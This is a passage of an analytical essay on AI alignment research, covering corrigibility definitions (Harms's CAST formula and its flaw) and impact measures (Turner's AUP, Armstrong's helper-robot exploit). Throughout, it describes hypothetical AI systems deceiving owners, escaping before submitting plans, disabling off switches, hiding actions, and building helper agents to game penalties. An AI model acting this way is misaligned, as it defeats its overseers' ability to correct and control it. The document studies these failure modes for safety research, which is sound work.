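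A different reader proposed that the AI should keep its effects easy to undo. It would prefer plans that left it easy to return the world to the state it would have been in had the AI done nothing. If someone asked for a strawberry on the bottom plate of a stack, it would set the other plates aside instead of smashing them. The proposer immediately noticed that putting the strawberry on the plate and convincing the owner that it isn't there might count as a smaller change than doing it in plain sight. In another exploit, the AI ignores the request until its exasperated owner puts the strawberry there, then considers the job done. Someone else pointed out that a robot that is careful with plates will get thousands more jobs in kitchens, so one that smashes them has less impact on the world.

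Critics needed no equation for any of this, because the proposer had said what the AI should keep small and which world to compare with.

"Myopia", the principle that an AI should care only about the near future, was vaguer, so one participant wrote a comic story in which three readings of it fail. The first AI has no concept of next week, but it can't understand why people plant seeds, so it investigates and learns that next week exists. The second was trained only on goals that end within a week, but acquires longer-term goals anyway. The third truly doesn't care about next week, but reasons that a later copy of itself will, and makes a deal with that copy. The story is about as close as the thread came to a counterexample to myopia, though a fourth reading might survive.

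Less specific principles tended to attract questions. One list told the AI both to defer to its operators and to make sure they understood the consequences, and a reader asked which came first. Another participant wanted the AI to avoid affecting or thinking about anything outside a small region of space and time, but pointed out that an AI can't prevent accidental effects on places it isn't allowed to think about. The participant suggested choosing tasks where the two rules don't conflict, and otherwise having the AI stop and report an error.

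A participant compared a safe AI to an engineer on contract, who submits a plan and waits for approval. A critic replied that this assumes that *writing* the plan is safe. An AI that wants to write a good plan would do better with more books and computing power, so it has a reason to escape before it submits anything.

The thread shows that prose can attract exploits when a principle specifies what the AI should bring about. It doesn't show how often prose attracts them, because many lists received little or no criticism. Participants also knew they were in a contest with Yudkowsky.

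Christiano thought a list of principles was the wrong level of abstraction, because knowing that a corrigible AI "shuts down when asked" doesn't help anyone build one. He suggested imagining an AI that breaks a valuable vase while cleaning. It can admit it, sweep away the pieces without mentioning them, make a feeble attempt to hide the loss, or buy an identical vase and lie convincingly. The owner's ratings would fall across the first three responses, but the fourth would get a perfect rating because the owner wouldn't notice anything wrong. Highly rated behavior therefore falls into two separate groups, honest and thoroughly deceptive. Christiano called this distinction "crisp" because it doesn't depend on exactly where anyone draws the line.

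Readers asked what crispness was and how it would help. One wondered whether the two groups would stay separate when the AI could choose among far more than four actions. Christiano didn't think anyone could write down a mathematical space in which the groups were disconnected. If someone could, he said, "we'd probably be done". He still thought the difference was real, and that skeptics needed to explain it away. In his view, they made no progress on that by asking how any definition could cover all the ways to mess with people.

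The participants may not have been discussing the same thing. *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled*, which expands one of the entries, notes that researchers use "corrigible" in many ways. The participant who proposed the small region of space and time wasn't sure that Yudkowsky had a coherent concept in mind.

### Harms's definition and his formula

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, has stated the same idea of corrigibility in both forms. His proposal, Corrigibility as Singular Target (CAST), is to train an AI with corrigibility as its only goal, since any other goal might give it a reason to resist correction. In Doom Debates' *AI Corrigibility Debate* (2025), he compared a corrigible AI to a good personal assistant, who brings decisions back to the boss along with anything the boss might not know.

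Harms calls the person or people in charge the principal. In his 2024 English definition, a corrigible agent "robustly acts to empower the principal" to freely fix flaws in its structure, thoughts or actions. The agent should particularly avoid causing problems that the principal didn't foresee. "Robustly" means that a damaged agent keeps behaving well or else stops and reports the fault. "Freely" rules out manipulating the principal. Harms acknowledged that the definition still left unclear what counts as fixing a flaw, or even who counts as the principal.

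One researcher read the proposal carefully and concluded that it amounted to doing what the principal wants. Harms disagreed. He imagined wanting, on Monday, to wake up on Tuesday with a desire to exercise, but not trusting an AI to rearrange his brain. An AI that did what he wanted might manipulate him into wanting to exercise, whereas a corrigible one would stick to his instructions. The researcher replied that an AI that did what Harms wanted would notice his mixed feelings and ask. Harms objected that such an AI could still go against what people told it if it misjudged their preferences, but the researcher still thought that all of Harms's examples amounted to doing what the principal wants.

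Harms tried to be more precise because people with only an intuitive idea of corrigibility can gloss over problems by picturing the AI as a helpful human servant. A mathematical version lets them check whether a corrigible agent would behave well in a toy problem. But he warned that a formula probably wouldn't capture the right concept and might keep people from noticing a better one nearby. Nobody could calculate his formula for a realistic situation, so developers would have to train an AI on an approximation. He thought they would do better to train it on carefully chosen examples of corrigible behavior, because people are good at spotting subtle misbehavior in a concrete case.

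The formula measures power, which people have when their values shape the world through their actions. Harms's example is Queen Alice, who values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders pizza 90% of the time and each of the other two 5% of the time. If her servants bring what she orders 70% of the time and each other dish 15% of the time, her meals are worth 44.5 to her on average. A queen with random tastes would order each dish equally often, and the resulting meals would be worth an average of 13.3 by Alice's values. Alice's power is the difference, about 31. If her servants always bring what she orders, her power rises to about 57. But if they read her face and bring her favorite dish whatever she orders, she eats pizza every night and has zero power.

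To get this last result, the formula supposes that the person's real values differ from the ones behind their action. In a simplified version, where actions reveal exactly the values behind them, it is:

power = the average of v(W(v′, v)) − v(W(v′, v′))

W(x, y) is the world that results when a person with values x acts as someone with values y would. Both terms involve a person whose real values are v′, and both use v to score the resulting world. In the first term, the person mistakenly acts as someone with values v would. In the second, they act on their own values. The difference between the terms is large when the world responds to what people do, and zero when an AI reads their minds and ignores their actions. Subtracting the second term also means that someone with no influence scores zero.

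The formula draws v and v′ independently from a fixed list of possible values. Harms had noticed that if the formula used people's actual values, an AI could increase their power by making those values more random. His full measure of corrigibility also multiplies the gain in power by a factor that falls if people's values differ from what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. Harms agreed with a reader who objected that this factor would stop the AI from protecting people against manipulation by others, since their values would then differ from what the manipulators would have made them.

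### Two terms that cancel

In 2025 Harms reported that an AI maximizing this formula would ruin the universe. Suppose people are equally likely to prefer a garden or a library, and they value their favorite at 1, the other at 0 and a wasteland at −10. An obedient AI builds whatever a person's action calls for. A ruinous AI obeys if the action doesn't match the person's real values, but creates a wasteland if it does. The table gives the value of the first term minus the second for each AI.

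| The two sets of values | Obedient AI | Ruinous AI |
|---|---|---|
| v and v′ are the same | 1 − 1 = 0 | −10 − (−10) = 0 |
| v and v′ are different | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−10) = 11 |
| Average | 0.5 | 5.5 |

When v and v′ are the same, both terms describe a person acting on their own values. The wasteland appears in both and cancels, so it doesn't affect the AI's score. When they differ, the first term describes a person acting against their own values. The AI obeys and scores 1. The second term still describes someone acting on their own values, so it contains the wasteland, and subtracting −10 adds 10 to the score.

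Outside the formula, people mostly act on their own values, so the AI would create a wasteland in nearly every real case and obey only someone who had asked for the wrong thing by mistake. The AI can do a lot of damage through the second term without access to v, the values used for scoring, if there are outcomes that almost everyone hates. Harms had originally reasoned that it couldn't do much damage there because it has only v′.

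The simplest repair is to delete the second term. In the example, the obedient AI then scores 1 and the ruinous AI scores −4.5. Harms worried that this version might respond to an unclear instruction by gathering power until somebody clarified what they meant, if most possible values would favor an AI that did so.

He also considered drawing a third set of values, v*, and using it as the person's real values in the second term:

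power* = the average of v(W(v′, v)) − v(W(v*, v′))

The wasteland no longer cancels, and the obedient AI wins by 0.5 to 0.25. But the minus sign can still reward harm. Suppose the AI could build a garden that garden lovers value at 1 and library lovers at −10, or a library with those values reversed. An AI that always built the one its principal asked for would score 5.5. Harms had come close to this problem in 2024, when he noted that an AI could raise its score by making worlds built for some values as bad as possible for others. He called this "somewhat worrying" but did not discuss it further.

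After the 2025 discovery, his main advice was not to trust his math. He thought the third set of values made the formula more complicated without capturing what power means, and he kept the math only as a cautionary tale.

### Checkable and checked

Harms said that none of the researchers who read his work seemed to notice the error. He also said that few people had scrutinized the math and that, as far as he knew, no colleague at MIRI had seriously vetted it. He found the error himself while working through a toy example at a reader's request. Someone who suspected the second term could have found the error with four small subtractions, but the formula was public for more than a year before anyone did them.

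Harms had told readers that the formula was "assuredly wrong" and that nobody should train an AI on it, so they may have seen little reason to check it. Even after the error came out, one admirer of CAST wrote that they hadn't paid much attention to the formalism and didn't see why it would matter for current ways of building AI. Some readers did engage with the mathematics, as the objection about manipulation by others shows. But Harms had already called that part of the measure crude, and its consequences were easy to put into words, whereas the minus sign looked harmless.

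The ruinous AI is a counterexample to the formula. Harms kept the English definition and still regards corrigibility as the best target for developers who insist on building very powerful AI, though he would rather they didn't. Proponents of impact measures have similarly given up formulas while keeping the ideas behind them. Harms's choice is reasonable, since nobody would describe turning the world into a wasteland as empowering the people in it. But the definition excludes this case only because readers already know what "empower" means. Anyone who wanted to measure empowerment would have to specify what they were comparing it with, and could repeat the mistake in the formula.

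The English version hasn't passed any practical test either. According to Robert Wiblin's summary of a podcast interview, Harms says that essentially no empirical work has followed CAST, whether benchmarks or training runs.

### Gillen's ship

CAST also relied on the basin. Harms hoped that an almost-corrigible AI would help its developers find and fix its remaining flaws. Jeremy Gillen, a former MIRI researcher who argued the other side on Doom Debates, agrees that corrigibility is a good target but doubts that developers can reach it by patching one flaw after another. He makes the case in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), which contains no formula.

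Suppose a shipbuilder can test a new kind of cargo ship only on a lake, but has to promise the customer that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The early tests reveal leaks and drag, and the builder fixes them. Soon the ship passes every test, and more testing on the lake won't reveal anything new. The builder now has to work out how hard waves can hit and how fast bolts rust, then strengthen the ship against damage that no test has shown.

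The danger comes after an AI has run a series of large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about why it does what it does. Developers can train away any bad behavior they see before then, but this may only teach the AI to pass their tests. Gillen gives human examples of flaws that would stay hidden. Someone's habits may please their parents and teachers for years, until they examine those habits and decide which ones they endorse. Someone else may behave well because they imagine a mentor's approval, but consult the mentor only on subjects where the mentor knows more. Once they know more than the mentor about everything, the mentor no longer restrains them. An AI with a flaw like this couldn't warn its developers, because it too would be guessing about its future self.

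This is a counterexample to the assumption that developers can keep seeing flaws until they have fixed them all. It persuaded Harms, who also came to think that the basin picture confuses two kinds of distance. An AI may be close to perfect corrigibility in how it behaves but far from it in how it is built. For instance, if no neural network could be perfectly corrigible, developers with a nearly corrigible one would have to start again with a different design, even if the remaining improvements had looked easy.

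Some other readers were also persuaded, including one who had been fairly optimistic and now agreed that there "really isn't much of a basin". Another reader asked why there couldn't be a middle stage, in which the AI starts to run into its flaws but still wants to report them. Gillen accepted that this could happen, but thought most such changes would be sudden, like realizing that you don't endorse a habit. The reader pointed out that people often take years to break a habit and tend to lose their religion in stages. Gillen conceded that religion was a decent analogy, with the developers as the pastor who tries to catch the doubts in time.

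A third reader attacked the comparison with ships. Engineers can test how ten years of rust would weaken a ship's joints by putting them in warm seawater, which corrodes them that much in about a month. Developers might similarly find ways to speed up an AI's self-examination and see the effects during testing. The comparison with ships can't settle whether this is possible, since that depends on facts about AI.

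Gillen had written that the cycle of testing and fixing would run out of "fuel", and the same reader, after going through the essay twice, still didn't know what the fuel was. Gillen accepted one of the reader's several guesses as close enough, namely that developers would run out of safe tests that could teach them anything about unsafe conditions. They then disagreed about what "corrigibility" meant. The reader thought an AI was corrigible if it revised its beliefs sensibly whenever someone corrected it. Gillen replied that the word had never meant that, because such an AI would eventually be sure enough of its own view to stop deferring. Gillen came to suspect the reader of arguing in bad faith and stopped responding.

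Elsewhere in the discussion, Gillen wrote that it is hard to make progress on such topics "unless it's a bit more formal", partly because researchers need to be able to build on one another's work.

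## Authors can fall back from the formula to the idea: impact measures

Between 2017 and 2020, researchers on impact measures published a series of formulas, most of them meant to repair a fault that someone had found in an earlier one. Critics also found ways around Alex Turner's attainable utility preservation (AUP), but Turner kept defending the idea behind it, which he could state in a sentence.

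### Compared with what?

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) split the design of an impact measure into two choices: a baseline state to compare the actual state of the world with, and a way to measure the distance between them. They built small grid worlds to show what can go wrong with each choice.

If an impact measure uses the world's starting state as its baseline, the robot may prevent changes caused by other people as well as its own. Turner calls this clinginess. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries sushi toward a hungry customer while a robot crosses the restaurant. Eating the sushi would be irreversible, so the robot takes it off the belt. If the designer tells the robot to disregard what other people do, it can get them to break things on its behalf, which Turner calls scapegoating.

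Another baseline is the world in which the robot did nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein took this to mean that the AI was never switched on. Later researchers assumed an AI that is present but idle, which is slightly different because, as *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) points out, its presence alone can affect things. In both versions the customer would have eaten the sushi, so the robot leaves it alone.

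The new fault is offsetting. In another grid, the belt carries a vase toward a drop, and the robot earns a reward for taking it off. If the robot had done nothing, the vase would have smashed, so an intact vase counts as a difference and the robot is penalized for it every turn. It therefore collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt. The AI that cures cancer and then causes as many deaths elsewhere does the same thing on a larger scale. In *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures*, Turner also raised a form of the clinginess problem, objecting that penalizing every departure from the do-nothing world "locks us into a particular world-history".

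Turner's remedy, which Krakovna and colleagues adapted, was to compare the world after the robot acts with the world as it would have been if the robot had done nothing *just now*. Once the vase is off the belt, it is off in both worlds, so the robot has no reason to put it back. To catch delayed effects, the designer runs both worlds forward and compares the results. Krakovna and colleagues themselves pointed out a fault in this baseline. If a robot is driving along a winding road, doing nothing at any moment means a crash, so the robot is not penalized for spilling coffee in a car that would otherwise have crashed.

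The measure of distance can also fail. The simplest one asks whether the robot could still return the world to the baseline. A robot that has broken one vase can't, and neither can a robot that has broken a hundred, so both pay the same. Krakovna and colleagues replaced it with relative reachability:

penalty = the average, over all states s, of max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0)

R is how easily the robot can get from one state to another. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the robot can get there and 0 if it can't. Two vases that nobody can mend have four states: both intact, only the left one intact, only the right one intact, and both broken. A robot that starts with both intact can reach all four. If it breaks one vase, it can reach only two, so the penalty is 0.5. If it breaks both, it can reach only one, and the penalty is 0.75. In the experiments, relative reachability with the step-by-step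 baseline avoided clinginess, offsetting and indifference to the amount of damage.

None of these exploits needs much algebra, and some prose versions are just as open to them. "Leave the world as you found it" gives a baseline, so a critic can raise the sushi example at once. With "Do not change the world more than you must", the critic first has to ask what baseline the proposer is using.

### Attainable utility preservation

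Turner came to think that the problem was measuring effects on the world at all. Rearranging stars that nobody can reach would be an enormous physical change, but it would hardly matter to anyone. He proposed instead that "Impact is change to our ability to achieve goals." People can still do nearly everything they could before if an AI paints one car pink, but not if it fills the universe with pink cars.

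The formula he published in 2018 is long, but its core is short:

penalty(a) = the average of |Q(u, a) − Q(u, nothing)| over a set of goals u

total(a) = task score − penalty(a) / (N × unit)

Q(u, a) is how well the agent could do at goal u if it took action a and then pursued only u. The measure compares this with how well the agent could do if it took the do-nothing action instead. Because the measure uses the absolute value of the difference, it penalizes the agent for gaining abilities as well as for losing them, and no later action can cancel a penalty. The full version covers every goal that a computer program could score, giving more weight to simpler ones, but a designer could use just a handful.

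To set the scale, Turner imagined a device that makes one paperclip when the agent sends it a signal, and took the penalty for using it as the unit. N is the number of these units the agent is allowed. The task score can't exceed 1, so, as in Armstrong and Levinstein's scheme, the agent never takes an action with a scaled penalty above 1. If the unit comes out as zero, every action gets a penalty of 1.01 and the agent stops.

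In Turner's small example, a robot has to get a square painted. It can knock over a bucket of paint or go into a closet through a one-way door. N is 1 and the unit is 0.5. The first four rows give Q for four goals, where 1 means the robot could still achieve the goal.

| | Do nothing | Knock over the paint | Enter the closet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square painted | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Square unpainted | 1 | 0 | 1 |
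| Robot in the closet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Robot outside the closet | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average change | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Scaled penalty | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Task score | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |

The robot spills the paint, then does nothing else.

The same formula can keep a robot from disabling its off switch. Suppose the goals are to stand in each of three squares, and the robot thinks there is a 95% chance that someone is about to switch it off. Once it is off, it can't achieve any of them. Disabling the switch would therefore raise all three scores from 0 to 1 in 95% of cases, which gives an average change of 0.95 and a scaled penalty of 1.9. No task is worth that much, so the robot leaves the switch alone. Penalizing gains matters here. When Krakovna and colleagues measured change against a world in which the agent had never acted, agents penalized only for losing abilities disabled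 the switch, while agents also penalized for gaining them did not.

Turner also proved that an agent can't change how well it could do at its own goal without changing how well it could do at some other goal. A useful action therefore always incurs some penalty. The theorem doesn't establish how large the penalty is, so a catastrophic action might still incur only a small one.

The formula also differs from the sentence it came from in measuring the *agent's* ability to achieve goals rather than *ours*. Turner made the substitution because human abilities are complicated to measure, and he expected the two to rise and fall together. Several of the exploits work by changing one without a matching change in the other.

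### Ways around the penalty

Turner's post listed exploits that he and others had found. One of them, observational wireheading, works because each goal u scores only what the agent does and observes. Suppose one of the goals is to see an intact vase. Before smashing the vase, the agent builds a device that detects when the agent is pursuing that goal and then shows its camera a picture of an intact vase. Smashing the vase then leaves Q for that goal unchanged. This exploit is not an objection to the prose version, because a picture of a vase doesn't preserve anyone's ability to have a vase.

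Another exploit is offsetting in advance. The absolute value prevents refunds, but the agent can still act early to keep a penalty from arising. Say a factory robot expects its plan to provoke a strike that would change what a lot of people can do. To avoid the penalty, it could spend the previous week getting the likely organizers transferred. By the time it carries out the plan, the do-nothing comparison already includes the transfers. This objection does apply to the prose, because "Don't change people's abilities" leaves it unclear whether transferring the organizers is a sensible precaution or another violation. When Turner tried to say which kinds of advance offsetting an impact measure should allow, he ended up unsure.

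The agent can also delay its impact. The formula covers only a fixed number of steps ahead and clears the agent's record of past penalties at the end of each period, so a bomb with a long enough timer incurs no penalty. Turner suggested periods of a hundred years, which would slow the exploit but not remove it. The sentence about our abilities has no time limit, so a bomb set to go off in 101 years clearly counts as impact.

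An agent can exploit the predictions in Q by concealing what it does, because those predictions include how people will react. If people might switch the agent off after discovering what it has done, discovery would change all its abilities at once. Turner saw this as mostly an advantage, since the agent would avoid doing things that people might object to. He added that it would do small harms only when it was practically sure nobody would find out. A critic can see the problem without the formula, because anyone who is penalized for provoking a strong reaction has a reason to hide what they do.

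A commenter used a game of Go to show a flaw in the formula. An agent is playing online against a friend called Rohin, and one of the goals is to beat him. The agent secretly replaces Rohin with a simple program but leaves his name on the screen. This almost destroys its ability to beat Rohin, but Q is calculated only from the agent's later observations, which can still show a victory over "Rohin". The commenter concluded that the formula wasn't measuring the ability to achieve goals in the usual sense. Turner attributed the problem to a separate mistake about which time steps the calculation covered, and expected to fix it soon.

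The most serious exploit was a helper machine. A commenter imagined the AUP agent shut in a box with a pencil. The agent has built a second AI, H, that conquers the world for it. If the agent writes "make paperclips", H calculates how many paperclips the agent could have made if H had never existed and makes exactly that many, so the agent's ability to make paperclips is unchanged. If H treats every other measured goal the same way, the agent incurs no penalty for building it. H can also build bombs big enough to blow up the moon, provided the agent can't detonate them. The commenter concluded that such an agent would not seek power itself but would build power-seeking agents, as long as they didn't share their power with it.

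This exploit depends on whose abilities Q measures. It doesn't work against the 2018 sentence, because an AI that conquers the world has certainly changed *our* ability to achieve goals. Turner instead argued that the formula would catch H too. To calculate Q for the paperclip goal, one imagines an agent that suddenly cares only about paperclips. That agent could take over the half-finished H and redesign it, so building a powerful machine would raise the measured abilities at some point. The commenter answered that H would be designed to prevent this. Turner still disputed it, and added that building H would waste resources, since the agent could achieve as much by doing the work itself.

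Another researcher focused more on the argument for safety than on any single exploit. The researcher argued that AUP is clearly unsafe if one action can be large enough, such as launching a complete plan at once. Turner never mentioned the size of actions in his argument, so it had to contain a gap. The researcher had once felt certain that a design of their own was safe, then found an exploit. They patched it, but it still bothered them that they had felt so certain without the patch. Turner replied that he hadn't claimed AUP was ready for highly capable AI.

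### Checking that every action helps

Turner's patch, intent verification, requires every action to help with the agent's actual task. If an action doesn't raise the best score the agent could expect on its main goal, compared with doing nothing, it gets a penalty of 1.01, which rules it out. Building a device that displays fake vases doesn't help a paperclip maker make paperclips, so it is ruled out. The rule assumes small actions, because an action like "go to the store and buy food" could include a detour. For large actions, Turner suggested that the agent follow the plan an ordinary maximizer would choose, and stop when the plan's impact became too large.

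He used this patch to answer most of the exploits, including the helper machine. The researcher who had worried about large actions thought intent verification might be too good. If it can do so much, it may be enough to make an AI safe by itself, and then the claim that AUP is safe when combined with it is a weak one. Intent verification also has a gap, because it excludes only actions that don't serve the goal. If building H is the quickest way to make paperclips, every step of the work serves the goal and passes. In his equations from 2020, Turner leaves out intent verification and tries to close the loopholes in other ways.

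A smaller patch drew an objection sooner. An agent could cheat by making the unit larger, since that shrinks every other penalty. Turner therefore gave a penalty of 1.01 to any action the agent expected to increase the unit. Rohin Shah, a researcher who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment, pointed out that about half of all actions would probably increase it a little, so the agent would lose half its options. Turner called this "a great point".

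### A robot that builds another robot

In *Appendix* (2020), Armstrong gave a fully worked example of a helper. A robot stands in a very long corridor and earns a reward for pressing a blue button at the far end. Alcoves along the corridor contain glowing squares, and any robot that steps on one can teleport from then on, which represents becoming very powerful. To discourage this, the designer adds a penalty based on a second goal, which is to stand on a red button that the robot can reach only by teleporting.

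Suppose the red button is worth 100 and each turn of delay reduces its value by 10%. The robot starts two moves from a glowing square and needs a third turn to teleport, so the red button is worth 72.9 to it. One step closer, the button would be worth 81, so taking that step instead of standing still changes the robot's measured ability by 8.1. If the penalty is heavy enough, the robot zigzags down the corridor, always staying two moves from the nearest glowing square, and reaches the blue button without ever becoming powerful.

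If there are building materials beside the robot, it can build a second robot in the next square. The first robot stays two moves from a glowing square throughout, so it incurs no penalty. It then does nothing for the rest of time, which also incurs no penalty, while the second robot steps onto a glowing square, teleports to the blue button and presses it. Even if the second robot's new power would affect the first robot's abilities, the second robot can cancel the effect. For example, it could damage the first robot but promise to carry it to the red button in the right number of turns if asked. The first robot never asks, but the promise keeps its measured ability at the right level.

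Armstrong then gave a general version. The agent builds a helper that watches it for one turn. If the agent starts pursuing any of the measured goals, the helper takes itself apart. Otherwise the helper pursues the main goal without restriction. The value Q(u, build) assumes that the agent pursues u after building the helper, and in that case the helper no longer exists. So for every measured goal:

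Q(u, build) = Q(u, nothing)

The penalty for building the helper is zero, assuming the agent can build it in a single action. Armstrong acknowledged that the most debatable part of his argument was whether an agent could build one step by step without raising its measured abilities. The corridor example shows that it sometimes can, and Armstrong expected a superintelligent agent to manage it in most situations.

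The exploit relies on two parts of the formula: Q measures the abilities of one particular agent, and the penalty for doing nothing is always zero. It fails against Armstrong's own older measure, which compares the answers to a huge list of questions about the world, so whatever the helper changes counts just as much as if the first robot had changed it. It also fails against relative reachability if the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted. The exploit becomes possible with the repair that removed offsetting, which compares the world with one in which the agent did nothing *just now*. Krakovna added the problem to her list of faults in that baseline, but wasn't sure whether the baseline was the only cause.

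Turner accepted this exploit. He wrote that an agent can make "our formal measurement of its power stop tracking the actual powers" it has, and he considered this the main open problem for impact measures. In 2018 he had told the commenter who proposed the helper machine that building anything so powerful would surely raise the measured abilities at some point. Nobody could check that claim for an AI that conquers the world with nanotechnology, but anyone can check the corridor example by counting the squares.

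### Penalizing the agent's own goal

Turner next tried to simplify the formula. He started with a version that had a single extra goal, survival, which earned the agent 1 point for each turn it stayed switched on. This is a reasonable stand-in for power, but an agent could build a machine that detects when it is trying to survive and holds it to its original chances. Its measured power would stay the same while its real power grew. Turner's solution was to measure the agent's ability to achieve its *own* goal, because no trick can make an agent better at that goal without making it better at that goal. After three more changes, he arrived at this penalty:

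penalty = λ × max(V(after a) − V(after nothing), 0) / (V(now) − Q(nothing))

V is how well the agent could achieve its own goal from a given situation. The denominator is how much the agent would lose by idling for one turn, which keeps the penalty from shrinking as the agent becomes more powerful. λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. The penalty applies only to gains, and no longer to the immediate reward the agent collects. In a grid world with an off switch, an agent using the earlier equation disabled the switch whenever λ was 1 or less. With the new equation, it did so only when λ was 0.125 or less.

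Armstrong replied privately that the helper still worked. The penalty is zero whenever the agent does nothing, so once the helper exists, the agent can stay idle forever. Turner agreed that this was now the weak point, but doubted that it was fatal. He wrote that critics had often told him some problem doomed AUP, and that the problem had usually turned out to be a design choice he could change. That record supports his doubt less than he thought, because changing the list of goals blocked one route to the helper but left open the route through the do-nothing action.

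Krakovna criticized the simplified formula more broadly. It sets the reward directly against the penalty, so she expected that, depending on λ, the agent would either do nothing or simply pursue its reward. She also argued that the formula can't prevent side effects even in principle, since breaking a vase doesn't make an agent better at an unrelated goal. Turner had tested it in only one grid world. Krakovna suggested another, in which an agent can put a strawberry on a plate, put it there while taking over the world, or do nothing. The formula would pass if it led the agent to put the strawberry on the plate without taking over the world, and fail if changing λ only switched the agent between takeover and doing nothing. Turner conceded that critics had given good arguments against his equations. He had been trying to stop a superintelligent AI from seeking power, not to protect vases, and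 still felt there was a better way to write the idea down.

### "Be nice"

By this time Turner preferred to explain AUP without the original mathematics. In a later review of *Towards a New Impact Measure*, he said that the post hadn't communicated the key insights well, and he restated the argument. He wrote that seeking power is the worst part of pursuing a goal, because unless an agent has an "evil" goal, it seems to have a reason to hurt people only to gain power. He called the version that penalizes gains in power "conceptual" AUP, to distinguish it from any equation.

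Shah questioned the version that penalizes an agent for becoming more able to achieve its own goal. Turner had written that he wouldn't be especially surprised if it worked even for a superintelligence. Shah replied that it couldn't work for a perfectly optimal agent. Turner's posts defined impact as a change in how much an agent expects to achieve. In a completely predictable world, an ideal agent might work out on Monday that it will seize a steelworks on Friday and make a million paperclips. On Monday it already expects to make a million paperclips, and on Friday, after seizing the steelworks, it still expects a million. By Turner's definition it has never gained any power, so it is never penalized. Adding chance changes little, since an ideal agent can't expect its own expectations to rise.

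Shah didn't think this mattered much in practice, because nobody will build a perfectly optimal agent. He also liked the versions of AUP with a list of other goals, and thought they measured power quite well except in very odd circumstances or when an agent was trying to game them. An agent isn't already pursuing those other goals in the best possible way, so its ability to achieve them can rise even if it doesn't expect to do any better at its own goal.

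Turner answered that the counterexample didn't apply to conceptual AUP, which penalizes changes in power as people intuitively perceive them. Someone watching the agent take the steelworks would say it had gained power, even if every event was settled in advance.

Shah said that he wouldn't call it a change in power even intuitively if he were the agent and had known all along. He added that if "intuitive" meant how things look to real humans, there were plenty of conceptual solutions to AI safety, such as "do what I mean", "don't do bad things" and "promote human flourishing". Turner explained that intuitive power concerns opportunities that someone of roughly human intelligence could notice and use, so a large sum of money would increase an agent's power even if the agent had foreseen it. He admitted that this had some strange edge cases, but thought it an advantage that the idea didn't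 involve human values in particular. Shah replied that "be nice", "follow norms" and "be obedient" didn't either, and that although an AI would need to know something about humans to follow any of them, it would also need this to tell what humans perceive as power.

Turner then said that the conceptual version was meant to ask an easier question, whether the problem would be solved if developers could reliably penalize an agent for intuitively perceived gains in power. He thought the answer wasn't trivial. Shah didn't see why the same question couldn't be asked about intuitively perceived niceness. He thought the main difference was that there was more hope of defining power without mentioning humans, but anyone who did that would have a formal definition again, and his original objection would apply. They continued in private, and Turner later clarified that he had been arguing only that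 the concept was correct, and that this should make people only slightly more confident that an implementation would work for a superintelligence.

Shah's steelworks case is a counterexample to the formula, and Turner was entitled to keep the idea, as Harms did after giving up his own formula. But Turner lacked a good reason to think that a penalty on perceived power would be easier to build than a reward for perceived niceness. His best reason was that someone might define power without referring to human values, but such a definition would have to be tested against counterexamples like Shah's. The conceptual version avoids them only because nobody has yet said how a machine should recognize power. Turner concedes most of these points in his final clarification.

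In another discussion, Turner tried to make the idea concrete by imagining a factory owner who tells Shah to make a lot of paperclips this month but threatens to fire him for increasing production capacity or upgrading the machines. Shah asked whether he could repair a broken machine, make the staff work longer hours, switch to steel that produced fewer defects, or spread propaganda so that people sent in their own paperclips. He said he didn't know which of these would count. He also asked what it would mean to work on curing cancer without becoming more able to cure it. Turner thought these were good questions and put off answering them.

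### A catastrophe without a power grab

"Don't gain power" is still a more definite proposal than "be nice". Nobody can describe a reliably nice AI that does terrible harm, but it is easy to describe an AI that causes a catastrophe without gaining any power. Krakovna imagined an AI that designs new viruses in a laboratory and carelessly lets one escape, killing most of humanity. Turner's simplified formula would penalize the AI for reading biology textbooks but not for causing the pandemic, because the pandemic doesn't make it any better at designing viruses.

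The escaped virus story works equally well without the formula. Conceptual AUP relies on Turner's conjecture that badly chosen goals tend to lead to catastrophe *because* they give an AI reasons to seek power, and the virus is a counterexample to that assumption. When another reader objected that an AI could kill someone without becoming more powerful, Turner asked why it would want to, if not for power. That is a fair answer about murder, but it doesn't cover accidents. One accident doesn't refute a conjecture about what tends to happen, but it does show that an AI could obey "don't gain power" perfectly and still be unsafe.

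Most of the general objections to impact measures also came in response to prose. Oliver Habryka, explaining a grant for Turner's work, wrote that research on impact measures was very unlikely to make much concrete progress on the core problems. Turner then asked readers, in 2019, for the *Best Reasons for Pessimism about Impact Measures*. Hardly any of them replied with an exploit of a particular equation. One reader pointed out that any computer doing important work gives off heat, which moves air molecules and eventually changes the weather, so that people meet at different times and have different children. The same reader suspected that someone would have to tell the AI which differences people care about, and that anyone who could do that wouldn't need an impact measure. According to another reply, no action has a low impact if the measure counts all such side effects, but if it leaves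 out whatever the agent can't predict, the agent may have an incentive to cause unpredictable effects on purpose.

Shah had already raised a similar objection in general terms. He doubted that any impact measure could be objective (independent of human values), safe and useful all at once. To show how easy it is to get the first two without the third, he gave the example of a penalty of 1.01 on every action. This penalty meets almost every requirement on Turner's list for a good impact measure, but an agent with it never does anything. Turner replied that people had wrongly called other problems with impact measures impossible, and that it is hard to tell "it can't be done" from "I don't see how to do it". Shah agreed that he had no proof, but he still wanted anyone who proposed an impact measure to explain why his argument didn't apply to it. His argument is about the idea of an impact measure,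 so changing the equation wouldn't answer it.

The replies weren't about equations, partly because the thread was a request for reasons to doubt the whole approach. They also didn't need equations, since the butterfly effect and the useless penalty are as easy to explain to someone who has read only Turner's sentence as to someone who has checked his theorems. The mathematics mainly made possible exploits like Armstrong's, which depend on exactly what the formula measures.

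By the end of his series of posts, Turner gave a 25% chance that a simple formula for avoiding catastrophes exists, and a 65% chance that some version of AUP would prevent AI systems less capable than humans from causing side effects in a very wide range of real tasks. He was no longer very excited about using impact measures to restrain advanced AI, because they would slow developers down and the first developer to set the penalty too low would undo everyone else's caution. He valued the work more for making people less confused about power.

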